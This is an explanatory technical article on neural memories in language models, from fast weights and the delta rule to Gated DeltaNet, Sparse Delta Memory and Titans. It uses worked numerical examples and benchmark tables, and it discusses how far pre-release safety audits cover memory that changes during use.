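# Neural memory that is trained during use, and the line between memory and weights

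## What is the difference between a model's weights and its memory?

Neural memory is a store of numbers inside a language model that changes while people use the model. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. In today's products, training sets the model's internal numbers, called its weights, before release, and nothing a user types afterwards changes them. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) builds a neural memory from a small network that keeps training while the larger model runs. *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a pool of vectors (lists of numbers) inside each layer of an existing model. Safety testers treat a model's weights and a user's text very differently, so it matters which of the two neural memory resembles.

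### One sentence through a model

If a model reads "Ines parked on level four" and the user later types "Ines's car is on level", the model should continue with "four". Training could not have supplied that answer, because the fact concerns one person on one day.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the pieces a model works with. Many tokens are fragments of words. MIT's *Transformers* (2024), a chapter of course notes, gives the example of "talked", which is split into "talk" and "ed". For simplicity, this example treats each of the five words about Ines as one token.

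The program then runs a forward pass, the chain of calculations that leads from the tokens to a prediction. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this chain for the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The program looks up each token in a large table and gets back a vector, which was 512 numbers long in the original transformer of 2017. The vectors go through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Inside each block, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last block, the program turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

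The weights are the numbers in the lookup table and in the matrices that multiply the vectors, and they stay the same for every text. The vectors that the model computes along the way, such as the one for "four" in the seventh block, are called activations and change with the text. When a design also contains weights that change quickly, researchers call the ordinary ones slow weights.

The attention step is where a model looks back at what it has already processed. For each token vector $x$, three matrices of slow weights produce three further vectors:

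$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query $q_i$ describes what the current token is looking for, the key $k_j$ describes what an earlier token can match, and the value $v_j$ is what that earlier token hands over if it does match. The program compares the query with every key by a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, weighted by those shares:

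$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

In the example, the current token is the second "level". An earlier block has mixed some of the first "level" into the vector for "four", so the key for "four" can contain information about the word before it. Ignoring the words of the question, suppose the query scores 3 against that key and 0 against the keys of the other four words. Since $e^3$ is about 20, "four" receives $20/24$, or about 83 per cent, of the weight, and its value dominates the result.

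The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program saves them in a list called the key-value cache instead of computing them again. The original transformer ran eight copies of the attention calculation side by side in each layer, with keys and values of 64 numbers each, so the cache for five tokens would hold $5 \times 8 \times 128 = 5{,}120$ numbers per layer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the list grows with every token and that its entries never change once added.

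### Where the weights come from

Training sets the slow weights by a very long series of gradient steps. The training program gives the model a piece of text, compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the prediction was bad. The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

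$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $2w$, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error $(2w-6)^2$. At $w = 1$, the loss is 16 and the gradient is $-16$. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises $w$ to 2.6, which gives a prediction of 5.2 and a loss of 0.64.

Training a real model repeats this step many times, adjusting billions of weights at once. Each document changes many weights, including ones that other documents also change, so nobody can point to where in the weights a given fact is stored. An ordinary model's forward pass doesn't change the weights.

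### The usual division

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes four stages in a model's ordinary life: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before evaluation, everyone who uses a given version has the same weights that the testers had. When a user types the sentence about Ines, those weights don't change.

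Context is the text a model has in front of it during use. Unlike weights, it comes from users and software after release, can be read by anyone with access, and is gone when the conversation ends. A chat looks continuous only because software resends the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for its coding tool, Claude Code, explains that the model keeps nothing between requests, so the tool sends the whole history each time.

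The key-value cache counts as context, even though it consists of numbers rather than text, because anyone who has the slow weights and the text can compute it again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for developers, customers can pay to have a cache reused, and this doesn't change the answer. Anthropic holds these caches only in working memory, for a minimum of five minutes or one hour depending on the price, and never shares them between organizations.

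Some products carry information from one conversation to the next, usually in a notes file. The software saves a line such as "Ines parked on level four" and pastes it into the context of a later chat. According to the Oxford essay, this is lookup and does not change the weights. If a note is wrong or harmful, someone can find and delete it.

Adapters are weights, but they are a borderline case. A developer who wants a model to behave differently can fine-tune it, which means running further gradient steps on a narrower set of texts. To save money, the developer may leave the slow weights alone and train only a small set of additional weights, the adapter, which the model uses together with the original ones. Two customers can then share the same slow weights and have different adapters. Training an adapter is still a separate job with a beginning and an end, and the developer can test the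 result before anyone uses it.

### A third kind of variable

In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) observed that neural network research had mostly confined itself to two kinds of variable, activities and weights. They saw no good reason for this restriction, since synapses in the brain change at many different speeds. They also argued that weights that change quickly can hold far more of the recent past than activities can, because a network with 1,000 units has 1,000 activities but a million connections among those units. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea to work in the early 1990s in which one network with slow weights learned to reprogram the fast weights of another.

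In such a design, the model may still give the right answer after the software discards the sentence about Ines. A Titans-style module takes gradient steps as the tokens arrive, changing its weights so that a suitable query returns something close to the value for "four". In MemoryLLM, a forward pass over the sentence produces new vectors that replace some older ones in each layer.

The memory state is the set of numbers the memory holds at a given moment, and the update rule is the procedure that changes them. Training shapes the update rule, which then stays fixed during use. Behrouz and colleagues call the process that changes the memory during use the inner loop, and the earlier training of everything else the outer loop. Wang and colleagues similarly divide their model into a static part (the existing 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2) and a pool of about a billion numbers that keeps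 changing.

| Store | Form of the contents | How they are written | How long they last | Who shares them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | A growing list of keys and values | The forward pass appends a pair for each token | One conversation; with paid reuse at Anthropic, at least 5 minutes or 1 hour | One user, or one organization |
| Text notes file | Readable sentences | A person or the model writes text | Until someone deletes them | Whoever the operator gives access |
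| Fast weights | A matrix of fixed size | A set formula adds each key-value pair | One sequence, starting again from zero | Nobody beyond that sequence |
| Titans-style module | The weights of a small network | Gradient steps during use | The current sequence, with gradual forgetting, unless an operator saves the state | Nobody else, unless an operator reuses the state |
| MemoryLLM pool | 7,680 vectors in each of 32 layers | A forward pass makes new vectors, which replace randomly chosen old ones | From one text to the next, while older contents fade | Everyone who uses that copy of the pool |
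| Fine-tuned adapter | Additional weights beside the slow ones | Many gradient steps in a separate training run | Until the developer replaces it | Everyone whom the operator serves with it |

For the neural memories, the last two columns depend at least as much on the operator as on the architecture. A memory state is a block of numbers that the operator can save, copy or erase like any other file. The operator could reset the same Titans-style module for every document or keep updating its memory for one customer for years.

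Surveys disagree on where to draw the line. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) counts activations and caches as contextual memory and reserves "parametric" for what training has put into the weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "parametric" for caches, adapters and edited weights alike, and distinguishes all of them from text and databases outside the model. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the slow weights from "memory" and sorts the rest by whether it has its own controls for reading and writing. That puts Titans and MemoryLLM in one group, and the key-value cache and several fast-weight designs in another. The survey also labels Titans "long-term", but the label refers to how far back information can still influence a prediction, whereas persistence in the table refers to whether the state outlives the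 session.

For safety, the grouping by Han and colleagues is the most informative because they compare how well an operator can account for the contents of each family of memory. Stores outside the model have the strongest support for tracing where an item came from and proving its deletion, while stores inside it have the weakest. But the internal family is very broad, so that rating covers both a five-minute cache and a permanent edit to the weights.

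### A claim in two parts

People who worry about neural memory often combine two claims. The opacity claim is that a memory state is as hard to read as ordinary weights. The audit claim is that the pre-release audit, meaning the tests and internal examinations a model undergoes before its public release, does not cover what the memory comes to hold afterwards.

Whether people can read what a system has stored is separate from whether an audit covered it. Slow weights are opaque, but the audit covers them. It also covers an adapter if the developer trains it before the tests and leaves it unchanged afterwards, and it would cover a MemoryLLM pool that a developer filled in advance and then froze. Anyone can read a notes file, but no tester saw the lines that a user added last week.

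The opacity claim compares memory states with slow weights, so it could fail even if a memory state looks like noise to a human reader. Slow weights come from more text than anyone could go through, while a memory state comes from a known starting state and a fixed update rule, applied to text that the operator may well have on file. An operator who has that text knows what went into the memory and can rebuild the state by running the text again. For MemoryLLM, rebuilding the state also requires a record of which vectors the program dropped at random.

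The audit claim also needs narrowing. Testers can examine the update rule and the starting state, since both exist before release. They cannot examine the state that a particular user's texts will produce, but they cannot see that user's future prompts either, and they test a sample of prompts instead. So the audit claim holds only if a changed memory can alter behaviour in ways that a sample of prompts would miss, or if the change lasts longer and reaches more people than a prompt does. The Oxford essay warns that learning during deployment could overwrite a model's safety training, because the same weights hold both. In Titans and MemoryLLM the slow weights stay fixed, so that warning does not apply directly. Any harm would have to come from the memory's influence on an unchanged model.

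## How can a matrix of fast weights store what a model has just read?

The simplest neural memory rests on one fact about matrices. The outer product of a value $v$ and a key $k$, which mathematicians write as $vk^\top$, is a table of numbers with $v_i k_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Multiplying this matrix by the key gives back the value, scaled by the squared length of the key:

$$(vk^\top)\,k = v\,(k \cdot k)$$

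If the key has length 1, the result is exactly $v$. A program can therefore store a key and its value as a matrix, and add the matrices for many pairs without needing more space. The sum is a matrix of fast weights. The hard part is getting one value back out of the sum without parts of the others mixed in.

### From two speeds of learning to linear attention

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a small network two weights, and the network computed with their sum. The slow weight held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed more rapidly and decayed towards zero, losing 1 per cent after every update. Hinton and Plaut taught the network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, damaged that knowledge by teaching it five new pairs, and then rehearsed some of the original 100. Early in the rehearsal, the unrehearsed pairs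 recovered nearly as well as the rehearsed ones, even when only ten were rehearsed. Hinton and Plaut explain that the knowledge of each pair is spread over many connections, so correcting the weights for one pair tends to correct them for others. This shared storage also explains why learning the five new pairs damaged the network's knowledge of the original 100.

In that network, the fast weights followed the same error signal as the slow ones. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's two-network design of 1991–92, which Schlag and colleagues describe, the slow network computed two vectors from each input and added their outer product to the other network's fast weights. Older associative memories also stored outer products, but their designers fixed the rule and supplied the patterns. Schmidhuber's slow network learned which patterns to produce by gradient descent.

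Schlag and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention without the softmax is the same system. Removing the softmax leaves a sum that a program can regroup:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_i = S_i\, q_i$$

In the form on the left, the program compares the query with every old key, so it has to keep them all. In the form on the right, it needs only the matrix $S_i$, and each new token changes that matrix by an addition:

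$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top$$

This additive write is Schmidhuber's outer-product rule. The softmax prevents the regrouping because it exponentiates the combined score of each query and key. Practical designs replace the softmax with a function that acts on keys and queries separately. Researchers call the result linear attention because its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length.

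For the sentence about Ines, the program adds one outer product for each of the five words and can then discard their keys and values. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) compares models by what they carry from one token to the next. A conventional recurrent network carries a vector, a transformer carries growing lists of keys and values, and a fast-weight model carries a matrix of constant size.

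*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this saving. Without the softmax, the best-matching key dominates the result less clearly, and the additive write never removes anything.

### Interference in a memory of two numbers

A memory of two numbers is enough to show the problem. The memory is a vector $m$ that starts at $(0, 0)$. Each value is a single number, and reading with a key $k$ means taking the dot product $m \cdot k$. The program should store the value 2 at key A, which is $(1, 0)$, and then the value 1 at key B, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1.

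The additive rule multiplies each key by its value and adds the result to the memory. The write at key A gives $m = (2, 0)$, and key A returns 2, as it should. The write at key B then gives

$$m = (2, 0) + 1 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

Key A now returns 2.6 instead of 2. Key B returns $2.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 2.2$ instead of 1.

Researchers call this interference. Its size depends on how much the keys overlap, as measured by their dot product, which here is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Reading with either key therefore returns that key's value plus 0.6 times the other key's value. If key B had been $(0, 1)$, the overlap would have been zero and each key would have returned only its own value.

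Keys with no overlap are called orthogonal, and in a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ keys can be orthogonal to one another. Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear-attention memory whose keys have $d$ numbers will make retrieval errors once it stores more than $d$ pairs. With keys of 128 numbers, a text of a few hundred tokens can exceed that limit.

### Writing only the correction

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive write with the delta rule, which dates from 1960. The program first looks up what the memory already returns for the new key. It then subtracts that from the desired value and stores only the difference:

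$$m_{\text{new}} = m + \beta\,(v - m \cdot k)\,k$$

The number $\beta$ is the write strength. It lies between 0 and 1, and the slow weights compute a fresh one for every token.

With $\beta = 1$, the write at key A again gives $(2, 0)$. Key B then returns $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ before anything has been stored there. The desired value is 1, so the difference is $-0.2$:

$$m = (2, 0) - 0.2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (1.88, -0.16)$$

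Key B now returns $1.88 \times 0.6 - 0.16 \times 0.8$, which is exactly 1. Key A returns 1.88, so its error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.12. Some error remains because the two keys overlap, and any change along key B also changes what key A returns.

The delta rule is one gradient step. Take half the squared error between the stored and the desired value as the loss:

$$L(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m \cdot k - v)^2, \qquad \nabla L(m) = (m \cdot k - v)\,k$$

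Moving against this gradient with learning rate $\beta$ gives $m - \beta\,(m \cdot k - v)\,k$, which is the rule above. The same derivation for a full matrix gives

$$S_{\text{new}} = S - \beta\,(S k - v)\,k^\top$$

Titans takes steps of a similar kind on a small network instead of a single matrix.

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) show in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that the additive write is also a gradient step, but on a different loss, $-(Sk) \cdot v$. This loss falls as the returned value $Sk$ grows in the direction of the desired value $v$. Its gradient is $-vk^\top$ whatever the memory contains, so the additive rule makes the same change even when the memory already returns the right answer.

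They also show that for a single delta-rule step to land exactly on the desired value, the learning rate must equal 1 divided by the squared length of the key. In the example, both keys have length 1, so a rate of 1 was right. A key of length 2 would need a rate of 1/4, and a rate of 1 would overshoot badly. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) avoids the problem by rescaling every key to length 1.

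The target in this inner loop is a value vector that the slow weights have just computed, whereas ordinary training uses the next token.

The inner loop also makes only one pass over the text. The two pairs in the example have an exact solution, $m = (2, -0.25)$, which repeated writing at A and B would approach. Hinton and Plaut draw this situation for a network with two weights, where each pair corresponds to a line and gradient descent converges on the point where the lines cross. A model that reads each token once usually stops short of that point. Zhang and colleagues explain that the outer loop compensates by differentiating through the memory updates, so the slow weights learn to produce keys, values and write strengths that make those updates useful.

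Zhang and colleagues also store each token's value under the key of the token before it, rather than under its own key as most designs do. The value for "four" would then go directly under the key for "level", which is where the model will look when it answers the later question. In their experiments, representative versions were competitive at language modelling and better at adding numbers longer than those in training.

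Fast weights can also calculate. Suppose $\beta$ can go up to 2 instead of 1, and the memory is a single number $m$. Writing the value 0 at key 1 with $\beta = 2$ gives $m + 2(0 - m) = -m$, so the write flips the sign. If the program makes this write for every 1 in a string of digits and skips the zeros, the sign of $m$ shows whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. According to Irie and colleagues, ordinary transformers cannot perform certain running computations like this. A memory state may therefore hold a result that appears nowhere in the text, which makes the state harder to interpret, even for an operator who can rebuild it.

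### Forgetting on purpose

The delta rule corrects one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear the memory when a text changes subject. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, add a forget gate. This is a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which the slow weights compute for each token and which shrinks the whole memory before the write. The resulting design, Gated DeltaNet, has this update rule:

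$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the program first shrinks the old memory to $\alpha_t S_{t-1}$, then reads it with the new key, and then writes $\beta_t$ times the difference between that reading and the new value. The formula reduces to the delta rule when $\alpha_t = 1$ and erases almost all of the old memory when $\alpha_t$ is near 0.

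Mamba-2, an earlier design, has a forget gate but keeps the additive write, so it can only free up space by weakening everything stored at once. The table shows four rules applied to the write at key B, with $\beta = 1$ and, for rules with a gate, $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Rule | Memory afterwards | Key A returns (should be 2) | Key B returns (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (linear attention) | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
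| Additive with gate (Mamba-2) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Delta rule (DeltaNet) | (1.88, −0.16) | 1.88 | 1 |
| Delta rule with gate (Gated DeltaNet) | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |

A gate of 0.5 erases stored values quickly, but milder forgetting also adds up. If $\alpha$ is 0.99 at every token and nothing refreshes a stored value, about 37 per cent of it remains after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000.

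Whether forgetting helps depends on the task. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights and tested whether they could retrieve one item from a long text. When the item was a number in a text of 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2 per cent, Mamba-2 56.2 and DeltaNet 18.6. On a pass-key test with 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 30.4. Gated DeltaNet's score on the number test fell to 29.6 per cent at 8,000 tokens, so the gate has not solved the capacity problem.

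Newer variants control forgetting more finely. Cerruti and colleagues explain that Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own forgetting rate, and that Gated DeltaNet-2 also separates how much to erase from how much to write. When they compared these designs in models with 350 million weights, Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest final loss, though the ranking may not hold for much larger models.

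### Fast weights in released models

Ordinary attention retrieves details precisely but needs a lot of computation on long texts, while fast weights need little computation but are imprecise. Many designers therefore build hybrids that contain both. Irie and colleagues compared several ways to combine them. In one, the fast weights receive a key and value only after these leave the attention window. In another, both memories receive every token immediately. They favour the second, because the fast weights can only help with running computations if they also process the most recent tokens.

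At least one family of released models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, uses fast weights, which are in its Gated DeltaNet layers. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) examines these layers in versions with 0.8, 4 and 27 billion weights. In the smallest version, each such layer runs 16 memories side by side. Each memory is a matrix of $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ numbers, for a total of 262,144 per layer. The model would need about 3,000 such layers to have as many fast weights as its 800 million slow weights, and models rarely have more than about a hundred layers of any kind.

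In *Sparse Delta Memory*, Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a Gated DeltaNet hybrid to compare with their own design. The hybrid had 8.14 billion slow weights and 2.2 million fast weights, a ratio of fast to slow of 0.03 per cent.

The audit claim is weak for models like these. Their fast weights normally start from zero for each text, so testing the model with a prompt already tests those weights in operation. Testing with only short prompts won't show the state that a million tokens produce, but it also won't show the effects of a very long context in an ordinary transformer.

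### One store for training and for use

A state of 0.03 per cent leaves little room for detail. Enlarging it is difficult because every token changes every number in Gated DeltaNet's matrix, so a state 1,000 times larger needs 1,000 times the arithmetic. Sparse Delta Memory, the design by Cabannes and colleagues, replaces the matrix with a long table of slots, each holding a vector. For each token, the model writes to only 64 slots and reads from only 64 in each copy of the memory, however long the table is.

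Scoring every slot separately would also take too long, so the slow weights produce two short lists of scores for each token, and a slot's score is the sum of one entry from each list. If the lists are $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, they define four slots with scores 3, 5, 1 and 3, and the program picks the slot with score 5. It can find the best slots from the highest entries of each list without adding up every combination. In the 8-billion-weight model, two lists of 480 scores cover $480 \times 480 = 230{,}400$ slots.

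The program then applies the gated delta rule to the chosen slots only, shrinking them, reading them and writing the correction. The other slots don't change, so a stored fact can survive a very long text if the program doesn't choose its slots for later tokens. Across the whole 8-billion-weight model, the state contains 7.96 billion numbers, nearly as many as there are slow weights.

A store of that size has room for more than the current text. Cabannes and colleagues trained the starting values of the slots together with the slow weights, so the table already contains knowledge from the training data when the model begins to read. The same lookup can return either this knowledge or something from the current text. To separate the effect of the larger state from that of the learned start, they trained models of about 1.4 billion weights with and without learned starting values. The scores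 below are percentages. The retrieval tasks come from the RULER benchmark and use texts of 4,000 to 131,000 tokens.

| Design | Starting state | Average on short tasks | Average on long-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Zero | 37.9 | 20.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Learned | 38.0 | 20.6 |
| Sparse Delta Memory | Zero | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| Sparse Delta Memory | Learned | 38.5 | 31.4 |

Most of the gain in retrieval comes from the larger state. On the short tasks, which test knowledge and reasoning, the larger memory is slightly worse than Gated DeltaNet unless training sets its starting values. Gated DeltaNet hardly benefits from learned starting values, presumably because its state is too small to hold much.

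Cabannes and colleagues trained 8-billion-weight models on 1.1 trillion tokens. On the short tasks, Sparse Delta Memory averaged 56.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 55.7 and a version with full attention 56.7. The differences were much larger in long-text retrieval, where Sparse Delta Memory scored 50.3 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 34.3 and full attention 61.3. On one task with many competing keys, Sparse Delta Memory scored 4.7 per cent and full attention 58.0. In a separate experiment, making the keys as distinct as possible raised Sparse Delta Memory's accuracy roughly tenfold, so part of this weakness comes from the same interference as in the two-number example, on a much larger scale. With the keys held fixed, accuracy still rose with the size of the state.

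The comparison on knowledge is biased towards the new design, because Cabannes and colleagues gave the competing models equal numbers of weights and equal arithmetic per token but did not count the memory table. When the table's starting values are learned, they add nearly 8 billion trained numbers, and a model with almost twice as many trained numbers ought to know somewhat more. This objection is weaker for long-text retrieval, where the smaller model improved from 20.1 to 28.0 per cent even with a table that started at zero.

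Sparse Delta Memory, a research design, blurs the line between memory and weights more than Gated DeltaNet does. Its starting values are trained weights, and new text changes some of them during use, so a long document can overwrite trained knowledge in the slots it writes to. The Oxford essay's warning about overwritten safety training did not apply directly to Titans or MemoryLLM, but it applies here to any safety training stored in the table. The operator can undo the damage by reloading the original starting values, and the 8 billion weights outside the table do not change during use.

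## How does a Titans-style memory decide what to learn?

The small network in a Titans-style memory changes a lot on tokens where it makes a large error and barely changes on tokens it already handles well. Behrouz and colleagues at Google Research posted the design on 31 December 2024. They argued that a matrix of fast weights is too simple to store very long texts, because it can represent only a linear relation between keys and values.

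### A network as the store

The store is a multi-layer perceptron, the same kind of network as a transformer's feedforward step. With one layer, it is a matrix of fast weights. With two layers, it multiplies the key by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix.

For each token vector $x_t$, the slow weights compute a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as they do in attention. The program then runs the key through the memory and compares the output with the value:

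$$\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

Here $M_{t-1}$ is the network after the previous token's update. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this loss the momentary surprise. For a one-layer memory, a gradient descent step on this loss is the delta rule.

Reading is simpler. The slow weights compute a query, and the program runs it through the memory without changing anything.

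*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a post for a general audience, illustrates surprise with two examples. The word "cat" causes little surprise if the memory already predicts an animal, while a banana peel in a financial report causes a lot. These examples are slightly misleading, because the key and the value in the loss both come from the current token. A token is surprising when the memory fails to return its value given its key, not when it differs from a guess about the next word. Early in a text, when the memory has stored almost nothing, even ordinary words can be surprising in this sense.

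Because the loss is the squared error, its gradient also grows in proportion to the error, with no upper limit. According to the same post, such losses make a model sensitive to outliers, such as a single typo in a long document. The post describes a variant called YAAD that uses the Huber loss, whose gradient stops growing once the error is large.

### Momentum and forgetting

A memory that followed only the momentary surprise could miss part of an important passage. After a few large steps, the gradient may become very small even though the passage continues. Behrouz and colleagues compare this with human memory, where one surprising moment can make a person remember the whole episode. They therefore add a second quantity, $S_t$, which carries earlier surprise forward. With $g_t$ standing for the momentary surprise at token $t$, the full update rule is:

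$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\, g_t$$

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The step size $\theta_t$ sets how much the current gradient changes the memory. The momentum $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous change the program applies again. The forgetting rate $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old memory that the program removes, whereas in Gated DeltaNet $\alpha$ was the share that remained. The slow weights compute all three for each token. When the text changes subject, they can set $\eta_t$ near 0 to drop the earlier surprise, or $\alpha_t$ near 1 to clear the memory.

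A memory with just one number, $M$, shows how the parts interact. $M$ starts at 0, with a loss of $(M - v)^2$, a step size of 0.1, momentum of 0.5, and, for now, no forgetting. The first target is 10. The gradient is $2(0 - 10) = -20$, so $S = 2$ and $M$ moves to 2.

The second target is 2, which the memory already returns. The gradient is zero, but half of the previous change carries over:

$$S = 0.5 \cdot 2 - 0.1 \cdot 0 = 1, \qquad M = 2 + 1 = 3$$

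With a forgetting rate of 0.1, the program first shrinks the old memory to 1.8, so $M$ ends at 2.8. In both cases, the second write made a correct memory wrong.

If the memory had reached 2 some time ago and the momentum had died away, the same target would have left it at 2. The update for a token therefore depends on what came just before it. Saving a Titans memory to resume later requires saving the momentum $S$ as well as the memory $M$.

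The example also raises a doubt about the reason given for momentum. According to Behrouz and colleagues, it helps the memory capture what follows a surprising event, even if those later tokens are unsurprising. But the carried-over term contains only gradients from earlier tokens. In the example, it pulls $M$ towards 10, the earlier target, and away from the current one. A later token that produces a high $\eta_t$ can prolong an earlier write, but this doesn't strengthen its own write. Momentum does improve the scores in their experiments, though perhaps for a different reason.

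### What training fixes in advance

*Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts the design to reinforcement learning, explains that the outer loop learns how to compute the momentum and the forgetting rate, but their values depend on the input. The following table divides the whole model in this way.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices that produce keys, values and queries | Outer loop | Fixed |
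| Rules that compute $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from a token | Outer loop | Fixed |
| Attention weights | Outer loop | Fixed |
| Persistent tokens (explained below) | Outer loop | Fixed |
| Keys, values, queries, $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ | The fixed rules, applied to the text | New for every token |
| Carried-over surprise $S_t$ | Inner loop | Changes |
| Memory weights $M_t$ | Inner loop | Change |

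The memory's error therefore only partly determines what it learns. The slow weights set the value that the memory should return and the size of the step towards it. They learned to do this during training on next-token prediction. In later self-modifying versions, such as Google's Hope, some of the rules in the upper rows also change during use.

The chunk size also affects the result. Processing tokens strictly one after another wastes the capacity of modern chips, so the program divides the text into chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk against the memory as it stood at the end of the previous chunk. If both targets in the example belong to the first chunk, the second gradient is $2(0 - 2) = -4$ instead of zero. Then $S = 0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 1.4$, and $M$ ends at 3.4 instead of 3. Likewise, a fact that appears twice within one chunk counts as new both times. Rebuilding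 a memory state from the text therefore requires the same chunk size. *TNT* (2025), a method for training such memories, combines several sizes in one model, with a global memory that works in chunks of 2,048 tokens and local ones that use chunks as small as 8.

### Three ways to connect the memory to attention

Like other hybrids, Titans uses attention for a limited stretch of text and the memory for the rest. Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two.

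In "memory as a context" (MAC), the model splits the text into segments. It uses the current segment to query the memory and places the retrieved vectors in front of the segment, as if they were additional text. Attention then runs over both, and its output updates the memory. Attention can ignore unhelpful retrieved vectors, and it also filters what the memory stores. Because its output mixes the current segment with retrieved vectors, the memory's earlier contents influence what it stores next.

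"Memory as a gate" (MAG) runs two branches side by side. One applies attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the other passes the input directly through the memory. A gate then combines the two outputs by using one to scale the other.

"Memory as a layer" (MAL) puts the memory before attention, so attention receives only the memory's output. Most earlier hybrids stacked their parts this way. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without attention, a version they call LMM.

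All three arrangements place a few persistent tokens at the start of the input. These are vectors learned in training that stay the same for every text. Behrouz and colleagues intend them to hold general knowledge of the task and to counteract attention's tendency to give too much weight to the first tokens of a sequence. They are ordinary slow weights, so an audit before release covers them. Despite the name, they do not carry information about a user from one session to the next.

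### Results from Google

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170, 340, 400 and 760 million weights, the largest on 30 billion tokens and the others on 15 billion. The table shows selected results for the largest size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing blindly among 20 equally likely tokens. Accuracy is averaged over eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning. Transformer++ is an improved version of the ordinary transformer, and Gated DeltaNet-H2 combines Gated DeltaNet with attention.

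| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 25.21 | 48.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet-H2 | 19.88 | 51.4 |
| Titans, memory alone | 20.04 | 51.5 |
| Titans, MAC | 19.93 | 52.5 |
| Titans, MAG | 18.61 | 52.5 |
| Titans, MAL | 19.07 | 50.9 |

The lead over the best earlier hybrid is about one percentage point. MAL's average is low almost entirely because of one social reasoning test, on which it scored 31 per cent while every other model of that size scored between 38 and 42.

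The differences are much larger in retrieval from long texts. The models had trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, and in one test they had to find a number in a text of 16,000. DeltaNet scored 5.4 per cent, Mamba-2 zero, the Titans memory alone 80.2, and MAC 97.4. But DeltaNet and Mamba-2 have no attention, so the comparison favours MAC. A later table from the same group includes two earlier hybrids of memory and attention, which scored 95.6 and 95.8 per cent on the same test. Most of MAC's advantage over DeltaNet may therefore come from combining memory with attention. The score of the memory alone is better evidence for the new update rule.

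Behrouz and colleagues also removed one component of the memory at a time. Accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7 per cent to 85.3 with a one-layer memory, to 85.6 without forgetting and to 87.1 without momentum. Removing the persistent tokens lowered it only to 92.5.

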